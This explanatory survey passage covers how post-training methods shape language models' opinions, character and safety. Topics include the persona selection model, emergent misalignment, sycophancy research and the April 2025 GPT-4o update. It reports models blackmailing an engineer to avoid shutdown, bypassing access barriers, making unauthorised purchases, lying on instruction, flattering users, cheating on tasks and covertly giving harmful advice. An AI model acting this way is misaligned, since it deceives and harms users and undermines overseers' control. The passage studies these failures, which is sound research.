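Self-Rewarding PPO raised a Mistral 7B model's average score on four benchmarks from 30.0 after SFT to 32.4, whereas continuing SFT lowered it to 24.2 and SPIN lowered it to 28.3. With Llama 3 8B, accuracy at following precise instructions was 28.4% after SFT, 31.1% after PPO with a reward model trained on preferences, and 41.5% after Self-Rewarding PPO. But Zhang and colleagues got that reward model from other researchers, and one trained for the purpose might have done better. They also warn that their own reward works less well when the base model is weak or the demonstrations are poor.

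Self-Rewarding PPO treats the base model as an example of worse behaviour, so it still depends on a contrast even though it does not create preference pairs. SPIN and the classifiers contrast demonstrations with the model's own answers. All these methods suggest that a model can learn more from a contrast between better and worse behaviour than from good examples alone, which agrees with the experiments on unjudged pairs. None of the methods needs a person to decide which of two answers is better.

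Prompts and demonstrations provide no way to tell which of two answers is better when both are as good as the demonstrations. Wiliński and colleagues point out that their classifier provides less training signal as the model's answers come to resemble the demonstrations, and that it would have no difference to detect if the model matched them perfectly. A rater could still prefer one of that model's answers to another, so raters' preferences can continue to guide training after the demonstrations stop being useful.

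## What post-training changes in a model's values and character

Some researchers save copies of a model at intervals during post-training and ask each copy the same questions, to find out which kind of data shapes what the model says about contested questions. Win rates and benchmark scores do not measure this, and testing only the finished model cannot separate the effects of different training stages. The results suggest that demonstrations influence a model's opinions more than the usual account of preference tuning implies.

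### Stances on contested questions

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) assembled 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. Each saved copy of a model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral, and the team averaged these probabilities by topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and found 92% agreement with GPT-4o.

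The experiments began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, while Alpaca contains synthetic instructions and answers. SFT on WildChat raised the 3B Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and the change was almost complete after 9% of the training steps. SFT on Alpaca left that probability almost unchanged but raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15.

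Both models had learned the stance most common in their data. In the researchers' sample of examples on these topics, 72.3% of those from WildChat were neutral and 67% of those from Alpaca were supportive. People mainly use these data sets to teach models to follow instructions, so the models could learn these opinions without anyone choosing them.

Bhatia and colleagues then applied three kinds of preference tuning: RLHF with PPO, DPO, and SimPO. SimPO is a variant of DPO that has no reference model and aims for a fixed margin between the chosen and rejected answers. The table shows how much the probability of a supportive answer changed after tuning on UltraFeedback.

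| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues call the effect of preference tuning minimal, but some of these figures are too large for that description. SimPO's shift on climate change is larger than Alpaca's on immigration. DPO changed support only slightly, but it also reduced neutral answers by 0.10 to 0.13, and on immigration and climate change most of those answers turned into opposition. Still, all of these shifts are smaller than the one WildChat produced, most of them much smaller.

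The researchers' explanation is that the chosen and rejected answers in ordinary preference data express nearly the same values and differ mainly in length, tone and style. This fits the mathematics of preference tuning, in which the ideal model keeps its stance from SFT if supportive and opposing answers win equally often. But if supportive answers win even 51% of such comparisons, then at β = 0.1 the ideal model's odds of giving one rise by a factor of about 1.5, enough to raise a probability from 40% to 50%.

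To test the explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had a large Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They made two versions of the data, one that always labelled the supportive answer as chosen and one that always labelled it as rejected. On immigration, DPO on the first version increased the 3B Llama model's support by 0.53, and SimPO increased it by 0.15. With the labels reversed, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, a stance that had been unlikely after SFT. PPO barely moved the model in either direction, apparently because of its KL penalty, since a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts.

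Preference pairs can therefore change a model's stance if the two answers differ in stance, but the choice of algorithm matters too. Bhatia and colleagues report that a smaller β made DPO change the model less. The formula for the theoretical optimum predicts the opposite, which suggests that the DPO runs were far from that optimum.

Large commercial models may behave similarly. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a Google DeepMind team compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions given only SFT after pretraining. The two versions of each model behaved much alike in moral dilemmas, in how often they refused harmless requests or answered harmful ones, in how often they cheated on a programming task, and on 50,000 prompts from real users. The team had not expected this, and warned that it might not hold for other companies' models or for later versions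 of Gemini. Preferences could also have shaped the SFT demonstrations, if they were used to filter them.

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that when SFT produces an unwanted trait, deleting the demonstrations that display it often works surprisingly badly. The paper examines three traits that SFT-only Gemini has and other models lack: expressing negative emotions, being confused about the date, and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test. Knowing which stage of training produced a trait is evidently not enough to find the examples responsible.

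### Majorities and existing leanings

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the mixture of opinions in their training data, whereas Bhatia and colleagues used whatever mixture their data contained. They took American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree, and wrote 25 paraphrases of each question used for training. They then built 11 training sets in which one group's share of the answers ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They built similar sets for groups that differ in education or religion.

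They trained three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters along five paths:

- SFT alone
- SFT, then DPO
- SFT, then GRPO
- SFT, then DPO, then GRPO
- SFT, then GRPO, then DPO

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and favours those with higher rewards than the others. In the main comparison, only the last stage used an unbalanced mixture.

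All five paths amplified the majority view on questions that the training data covered. When 70% of the answers came from one group, for example, the model sided with that group more than 70% of the time. The leaning also spread, more weakly, to survey questions outside the training data. On those questions, it changed most as the group's share of answers rose from 30% to 70%, then levelled off.

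In theory, SFT should copy the mixture rather than amplify it. Scoring only a model's first choice could create false amplification, because an answer with a probability of 60% is the first choice every time. But the amplification remained when Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities, and when they tested the models on the training examples themselves. SFT also overshot its data in Geng and colleagues' experiment with headings. When Liu and colleagues' models reasoned before answering, their agreement with each group stayed close to the mixture.

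Liu and colleagues next tried to remove a model's existing leaning. They used SFT to train 11 copies of Llama 3.1 8B that ranged from almost never siding with Democrats to almost always doing so, and then trained each copy further on every mixture. A second round of SFT brought all of them to an even split when the new data were roughly balanced, with 40% to 60% of answers from Democrats. DPO on balanced data left them close to where they had started, and it brought a strongly partisan copy back to an even split only when the data clearly favoured the other party.

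The formulas for the two methods predict this difference. SFT trains the model to match its new data, whatever the model did before, whereas DPO keeps the reference model's odds if the verdicts are evenly divided. Suppose a model sides with Democrats 99% of the time. At β = 0.1, about 61% of the verdicts would have to favour the Republican answer to bring the ideal model to an even split. If the model started at 90%, about 55% would be enough.

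GRPO was less successful at restoring an even split, and from some starting points no mixture did so on the paths that included it. Liu and colleagues point out that a model learns little from GRPO when most of its sampled answers are the same, as they are in a strongly partisan model.

A model's training history can matter even after its answers have changed. Liu and colleagues tested interventions to flip the answers of models that favoured Republicans after their final training stage. One intervention, called Override, flipped 10% of answers if the model had been neutral after its first stage, but only 2% if it already favoured Republicans at that point. Training on another model's answers can also pass on preferences that nobody intended to teach. Smaller models that learned ordinary tasks from a partisan model's answers acquired its leaning, although the training data contained no explicit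 opinion questions.

Both studies narrow the claim that preference data select a model's behaviour. Comparisons select among the qualities that distinguish chosen from rejected answers, and leave other qualities largely as earlier training set them. Raters who judge a model's helpfulness have therefore not necessarily approved its politics. SFT was at least as effective as DPO at setting or removing an opinion, and was easier to control. But opinions suit SFT, because anyone can write the wanted answer to a survey question. The results are weak evidence about tasks where people can recognise a good answer but cannot write one.

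### One character chosen from many

Training on a narrow set of answers can change how a model behaves on very different subjects. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. To predict text by many kinds of people, a language model has to learn to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional ones and fictional AI systems. Post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* describes a user as talking to "a character—the Assistant—in an AI-generated story".

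The idea goes back several years, and Marks and colleagues claim no originality for it. They treat each training example as evidence about the Assistant. If the example pairs a prompt $x$ with an answer $y$, training favours the characters who would be likely to give that answer. In its simplest form this is Bayes' rule:

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(c)\, P(y \mid x, c),$$

where $P(c)$ is the probability of character $c$ before training on the example. Suppose a base model gives a 1% probability to the Assistant being malicious, and a malicious programmer is 20 times as likely as an honest one to slip a security hole into a program unasked. After one such example, the probability of malice rises to about 17%. Marks and colleagues think that fine-tuning does not follow this rule exactly, but they find it a useful guide to what a model will learn.

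The same reasoning applies to preference data, where a pair favours characters who would give the chosen answer over those who would give the rejected one. If each likely character is equally prone to give either answer, the pair carries almost no information about character. That would explain why ordinary pairs, whose answers differ mainly in style, left the stances of Bhatia and colleagues' models largely unchanged.

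Raters can reward the wrong character by accident. Marks and colleagues imagine a developer who wants an assistant to keep its system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever deploys it, confidential. The assistant could claim not to know the instructions, or it could say that it can't reveal them. Both replies keep the secret, but the first is a lie. A rater who checks only for secrecy would see no difference, yet training on the lie should make the Assistant more willing to lie elsewhere.

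#### Evidence from generalisation

The best-known evidence is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly on a narrow task makes it behave badly on others. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests, and it then sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. In a related experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, and gave the number of US states as 38. The bird names and the number of states are linked through the writer, since someone who uses those names probably lived when there were 38 states.

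The theory can be criticised as flexible enough to fit any result. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so the theory could also have explained a model that stayed friendly after such training. The training examples weaken this objection, since many of them insert a security hole for no apparent reason. Stronger evidence comes from a variation on the experiment, in which researchers trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the prompts to ask for it. That model did not become broadly misaligned, which fits the theory because an obliging programmer would also write insecure code on request.

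Training a model on statements about the Assistant can change its behaviour much as training on examples does. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

#### Evidence from inside the network

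Researchers can also study a network's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activity into features that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually work well on its post-trained version too, which suggests that post-training keeps most of the base model's concepts.

Some of these features connect the Assistant with characters from the pretraining text. In versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment, the feature that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Researchers could increase or reduce the misbehaviour by strengthening or weakening this feature. Lu and colleagues found a direction in the internal activity of several models that separates the Assistant from other characters and places it near helpful professionals.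 The direction already existed in the base models, where it seemed to represent people with similar traits.

Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be biased in favour of their theory. Features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that arise in post-training, so researchers may find more of them for that reason alone.

#### Evidence that fits less easily

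Assistants make mistakes that no human character would make. A model that is good at mathematics may answer that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "No" when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, then corrected itself in the same reply. Meaningless strings of text can also make some models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the limits of the underlying network, which they compare to an author who doesn't know enough to write an expert convincingly. The explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any odd behaviour could count as a poor performance of the right character.

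Post-training also changes how a model predicts text that the Assistant does not write. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant working out the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

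Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes, but they also consider explanations in which the network has acquired preferences of its own. Some internal features are also new. In one study, under 1% were specific to the post-trained model, and such features often concern refusals, false information or questions about the model's emotions. Post-training seems to add something to what the base model had, but it is unclear how much these additions matter.

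#### Critics and stronger reinforcement learning

The main dispute is over how much of an AI system's behaviour the Assistant character explains. On one extreme view, the network only simulates the character, as an operating system runs a program, and has no goals of its own. On the other, the network has alien goals and plays the character when doing so serves those goals. An intermediate view is that post-training might teach the network a simple rule for switching among characters, and the system could then pursue an aim that none of the characters has. Marks and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to switch to whichever character holds a user's attention.

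The forum essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that developers can easily select for human concepts such as "helpful" and "harmless", but calls the theory an incomplete model of current and future AI behaviour and considers it risky to rely on for making superintelligent systems safe. The post *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* attributes the weakness to reinforcement learning, which favours any strategy that earns reward, whether or not a human-like character would use it. It says that light reinforcement learning may look like selecting a character, but that under strong reinforcement learning "the persona frame completely breaks".

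Marks and colleagues concede that goal-directed behaviour does not require a character, since networks that start from random settings have learned superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone. They still expect language models to reuse characters, because post-training mostly rewards behaviour that a helpful person could show, and adapting an existing character is simpler than learning such behaviour from scratch. In their experience, the theory did not become less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training. This is an impression rather than a measurement, and the theory does not yet specify how much reinforcement learning would make it fail.

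### Training a character on purpose

Several groups have used these ideas to give a model a chosen character. Companies such as Anthropic, which trains Claude on a written constitution, shape their assistants' characters but do not publish the full method. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) provides an open version that combines preference pairs with demonstrations, with 11 characters including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones.

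A constitution of about ten first-person statements described each character. GLM 4.5 Air, the teacher, answered prompts while following the constitution, and the model in training answered the same prompts without it. DPO then used the teacher's answers as chosen and the model's own as rejected, so nobody had to judge any pair. An added SFT term kept the model likely to produce the chosen answers, much as in ORPO. After DPO, the model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and SFT on this text strengthened the character further.

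To measure the result without relying on a model's description of itself, the researchers gave the model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing its choice. A judge model then guessed the choice from the reply. Repeating this over 25,000 replies produced a ranking of about 150 traits. The rankings of a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the same constitutions. The trained models also resisted attempts to break their character better than models only instructed to play it, and they lost little or no general ability.

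These preference pairs were designed to differ in character, a difference that Bhatia and colleagues had found missing from ordinary preference data. But each set of pairs came from only two models, so DPO may also have taught some of the teacher's incidental habits. These results also don't show that pairs are necessary. In *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits*, Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Flash new traits by training it first on documents that described Gemini as having them, and then on synthetic chats in which it displayed them. The chats were effective at instilling the traits, including in situations unlike the training data.

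#### Reflections placed in pretraining text

If post-training can only pick from the characters that pretraining supplies, developers could put a suitable one into the pretraining text. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) did this in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, with models of up to 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of text. They selected about 10% of the documents, half harmful and half harmless by volume. At a random point in each, they inserted a first-person comment evaluating the preceding text against the principles of a constitution, with a special marker before it to show the change of speaker. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text.

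One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another only near the end. All the models then went through the same SFT, on demonstrations written in the voice of the new character. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, the 3B model trained on the comments from the start chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the late-exposure model. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, whereas the late-exposure model and the ordinary models put learning and creativity first. In a smaller model trained on a fifth as much text, early exposure reduced risky choices by only about 4 points.

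Comments near the end of pretraining protected the models from jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) at least as well as early comments did. Further training on chemistry texts raised the success rate of one set of harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60% in every model, including those that saw the comments early, until the researchers mixed in a little of the earlier safety data.

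Most of the advantage in moral dilemmas disappeared when Minder and colleagues used ordinary chat answers as SFT demonstrations instead of answers in the character's voice. They call the successful case persona binding, because SFT has to attach the assistant to the character from pretraining. In another test, they removed every demonstration that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with early exposure still cited that article about a fifth as often as it did after full SFT, while an ordinary model never cited it.

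Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training controls which character the assistant becomes but cannot install values that pretraining did not teach. Their experiments do not support so strong a claim. They used SFT alone, so they did not test whether preference tuning could install those values. Their models were also small, and the researchers inferred the models' values from the probabilities of multiple-choice answers, because the models often hedged or refused in free-form answers.

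#### Traits absorbed from stories

A model can pick up traits from characters who are not AI assistants. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people who ask each other for advice. In 100 of the stories, a helpful character responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. The model then chatted with simulated users about medicine, cooking, home safety and other subjects. It gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none in which the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations in which the user insulted it.

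Such a trait would be hard to correct with ordinary preference data. Raters comparing replies to polite users would see no sabotage to reject, so their choices would not train the model against it.

In another experiment, the stories showed a character's dislike of spreadsheets only through body language, while the character gave good advice about them. After training on these stories, the model Kimi K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over comforting someone 16% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories and 66% after stories in which the character seemed to enjoy spreadsheets.

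The models learned most from characters who resembled the Assistant. The researchers wrote stories in which helpful characters began talking about bees when told not to do something, and dismissive characters began talking about crows. They swapped the two habits to check that neither was easier to learn. In ordinary chats, Kimi K2.6 adopted the helpful character's habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive character's about 10% of the time. When instructed to be dismissive, it favoured the dismissive character's habit, so it had learned both habits and linked each to a type of character.

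Less obvious similarities also mattered. In one set of stories, the helpful characters differed only in whether their mugs and sweatshirts came from elite universities such as Yale or from less selective ones. GPT-4.1 adopted the habits of the characters with elite-university items in 49.6% of conversations and the habits of the other characters in 21.7%. The model seems to represent the Assistant as someone who might have attended an elite university, even though developers do not train it to have a degree.

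*Story Imprinting* both supports and complicates the persona selection model. The results are consistent with the model's claim that a language model represents the Assistant much as it represents human characters. But the stories contain no direct evidence about the Assistant, and some of the habits they teach, such as answering a prohibition with facts about bees, don't belong to any familiar character from pretraining. Fine-tuning therefore seems able to attach new habits to a type of character as well as select among existing characters. How often this happens in commercial training is uncertain, since developers mix stories with a great deal of other text. When the researchers diluted their stories with pretraining-like text in tests on a base model, the habits transferred much more weakly.

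## Successes and failures of preference data in deployed systems

Rafailov and colleagues argued that selecting a model's behaviour well is crucial to making it safe, effective and controllable. Commercial products test this claim on a far larger scale than laboratory experiments can, but they provide weaker evidence about causes because developers usually change several parts of the training at once.

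### From continuing text to taking instructions

To get a summary from GPT-3, a customer had to write something that a summary would naturally follow, such as several articles with summaries underneath. With InstructGPT, the customer could ask for the summary directly. OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for its developer customers in January 2022 and released ChatGPT that November. By April 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

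Preference data accounts for only part of this growth, because OpenAI also trained both products on demonstrations, and demonstrations alone can teach a base model to answer requests.

A model that follows instructions is also easier to correct after release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that when a GPT-4o update turned out to flatter users, the company reduced much of the problem by rewriting the system prompt, before it began to restore the previous model.

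OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions that could lead a model to make an unauthorised purchase or disclose private data. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, caused such outcomes at a rate of 18.8%, which fell to 8.0% when it was given a written policy on when to ask the user for approval. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 3.4% without the policy and 3.0% with it. The policy made less difference to GPT-6 Astra because better training had already lowered its rate.

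Obeying instructions can make a model less honest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It was more likely to follow a system prompt's instruction to assert something it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low. Similarly, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 when users requested it.

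Performance is the hardest of the three qualities to credit to preference data. OpenAI says that reinforcement learning teaches its reasoning models to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Reinforcement learning can reward correct answers as well as preferred ones, so the high scores of recent models are weak evidence of what preference comparisons contributed.

### What developers credit for safety

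Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes where RLHF worked and where it failed. It focuses on tests in which a model uses software tools in a fictional job and has a reason to misbehave. In the best-known test, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time.

The vast majority of Anthropic's alignment training for the Claude 4 models was ordinary RLHF on conversations without tools. Anthropic says this had been enough while people mostly used its models for chat. The company now thinks the models' blackmail behaviour came mainly from pretraining and that post-training failed to discourage it, though it had also considered whether faulty rewards taught the behaviour. When Anthropic put a smaller Claude model through a reduced version of the same alignment training, misbehaviour in the tests fell only slightly and soon stopped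 falling.

A model without tools has little opportunity to sabotage or blackmail anyone, so raters had few examples of either to reject. A preference for polite and harmless conversation evidently did not generalise well enough to other kinds of action.

Anthropic then tried several remedies, most of which used no preference pairs. It sampled a model's responses to situations much like the tests, kept those in which the model behaved well, and trained on them. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses rewritten to also discuss the model's values and ethics reduced it to 3%.

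A data set less similar to the tests worked equally well with a twenty-eighth of the data. In it, the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, whereas in the tests the model faces the dilemma itself. Documents about Claude's constitution also helped. Combined with stories about admirable AI systems, they cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Models that behaved better at the start of reinforcement learning continued to behave better throughout it.

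Anthropic concludes that demonstrations of good behaviour are often insufficient, and that it works better to teach a model to explain why some actions are better than others. Such an explanation compares actions in words, within a demonstration rather than a preference pair.

Anthropic reports that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have never resorted to blackmail in the test. But a perfect score can overstate the improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on artificial scenarios similar to the test, yet it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

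OpenAI attributes the better alignment of GPT-6 Astra to changes throughout training, from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. It trained the model on many examples of how to apply its Model Spec, a written account of how its models should behave, and penalised cheating and unauthorised actions. In one test that OpenAI built after training had finished, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around barriers such as access-denied errors 64% of the time, compared with 19% for Astra. Human preferences may have contributed to the grading, but the gains cannot be attributed to them specifically.

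### The flattering GPT-4o of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger users' mental health or make them emotionally dependent on the model.

OpenAI's usual post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses written by people or existing models. Reinforcement learning follows, with reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how memory was used and included newer training data.

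Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first account, OpenAI said simply that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its second, it described its diagnosis as an early assessment, and it did not publish an experiment that removed only the new signal.

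A small change in how rewards are weighted can have a large effect on a model's behaviour. Suppose a flattering reply and an honest one start out equally likely. The primary signal scores the honest reply 1 point higher, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 1.5 points higher. If the primary signal has 65% of the weight, the honest reply leads by 0.125 points, and at β = 0.1 the ideal model flatters 22% of the time. If the primary signal's weight falls to 55%, the flattering reply leads by 0.125 points, and the ideal model flatters 78% of the time.

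A thumbs-up rates one answer, whereas preference data in the strict sense records a choice between answers. Both measure the same kind of immediate approval and have the same weakness.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the model's sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. OpenAI also compared a small number of users' reactions to the new model with reactions to the existing one, and the users seemed to like the new model. This test relied partly on thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, so a model trained to win approval was likely to pass.

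Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and others were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because users had reacted positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended and changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user metrics look good.

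### How approval turns into agreement

Researchers had identified this weakness in preference data well before the GPT-4o update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to have written it. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

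To look for a cause, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer the human rater had chosen. It was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a large reward model. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of a rater's choice. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

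The researchers next tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness, on answers to 266 misconceptions. It gave a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception a higher score than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the false answers, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. These false answers were far more persuasive than typical ones because another reward model had been used to select each as the best of 4,096 attempts.

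Human raters also generally preferred corrections that came with an explanation, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The raters had no internet access and had not written the messages themselves, so their errors reflect how hard it is to recognise a convincing falsehood more than a wish to hear agreement.

Reinforcement learning had mixed effects on sycophancy in Claude 2. Some forms increased during training, but the model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. Sharma and colleagues infer that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed too.

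#### Newer measurements

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human comparisons. They separated appropriate agreement from sycophancy, because an assistant should agree with a user who is right. They used a language model to score how strongly each answer agreed with the user, and counted how often people preferred the answer that agreed more.

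| Data set | Who judged | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowd workers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters favoured agreement only slightly, and often when the user was right. The data sets differed more when users made invalid claims about morality or their relationships. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was more agreeable more often than it was less agreeable, by 23.4 percentage points. The margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, while in Community Alignment the preferred answer was less agreeable more often, by 2.3 points. They conclude that these data sets offer little support for the simple explanation that models learn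 to flatter from human feedback because people generally prefer agreement.

A weak preference can still have a strong effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a condition for when this happens. Suppose a user states a false belief and the reference model agrees with probability $p$. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing answers, and $m_0$ the average over its correcting ones. The ideal RLHF model then changes the probability of agreement by

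$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Sycophancy therefore grows whenever $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. If $\beta$ is large, this happens when agreeing answers have the higher average reward. If $\beta$ is small, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can be enough to increase sycophancy.

For example, suppose a user believes that people use only a tenth of their brains, and the reference model agrees half of the time. Every correction gets a reward of 1. Nine in ten agreeing answers get 0, but one in ten is unusually persuasive and gets 2. Corrections have a much higher average reward, and at β = 1 training lowers the probability of agreement to 38%. At β = 0.1, training raises it above 99.9%, because nearly all the probability moves to the persuasive answers. Raters who usually prefer the truth can thus produce a model that almost always agrees with the user's false belief.

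Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement. For each prompt in which a user suggested something false, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on these prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

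The researchers also derive the smallest correction that prevents an increase. It subtracts

$$\lambda = \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

from the reward of every agreeing answer whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. The penalty multiplies $m_1$ by $m_0/m_1$, which makes the two averages equal and leaves the probability of agreement where it started. In the example at β = 0.1, the penalty would be 0.77 points. Applying it requires a reliable way to detect both false beliefs and agreement with them, and Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with it.

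### Whose preferences count

InstructGPT learned from the preferences of a few dozen people, but ChatGPT later had to serve hundreds of millions. OpenAI conceded that a single default "can't capture every preference". When β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the reference model, is small, training can make the model almost always give the kind of response that only a narrow majority of raters preferred, so the choice of raters matters a great deal.

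Whether raters wrote the prompt themselves may matter as much as their culture or politics. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters will favour sycophantic answers more when they are judging replies to their own prompts. Such raters are likely to share any mistaken belief in the prompt and to reject a correction. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings and Chatbot Arena's votes both come from people who wrote the prompts. Chatbot Arena's raters favoured agreement with invalid moral claims more strongly than raters in the other data sets did. This fits the conjecture but does not establish it, because the data sets also differ in their questions, answers and instructions.

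Independent raters would reduce this bias, but like InstructGPT's contractors, they would have to guess what the user wanted. Companies therefore have good reason to collect feedback from users as well. OpenAI found that a thumbs-down usually meant something had gone wrong.

Personalisation can avoid choosing one group's preferences for everybody, but a model that adapts to each user may also adapt to that user's mistakes. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would let users choose among several personalities and was exploring ways to gather "broader, democratic feedback" on the default.

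Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured this risk in 14 models. They wrote messages from fictional users that invited inappropriate agreement, then placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before each message. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. Real profiles may be longer, sparser or less accurate, so the size of the effect in ordinary use is uncertain.

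### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2024, arguing that nobody's preferences are the right target for alignment. They criticised what they call the preferentist approach, which treats preferences as an adequate representation of human values.

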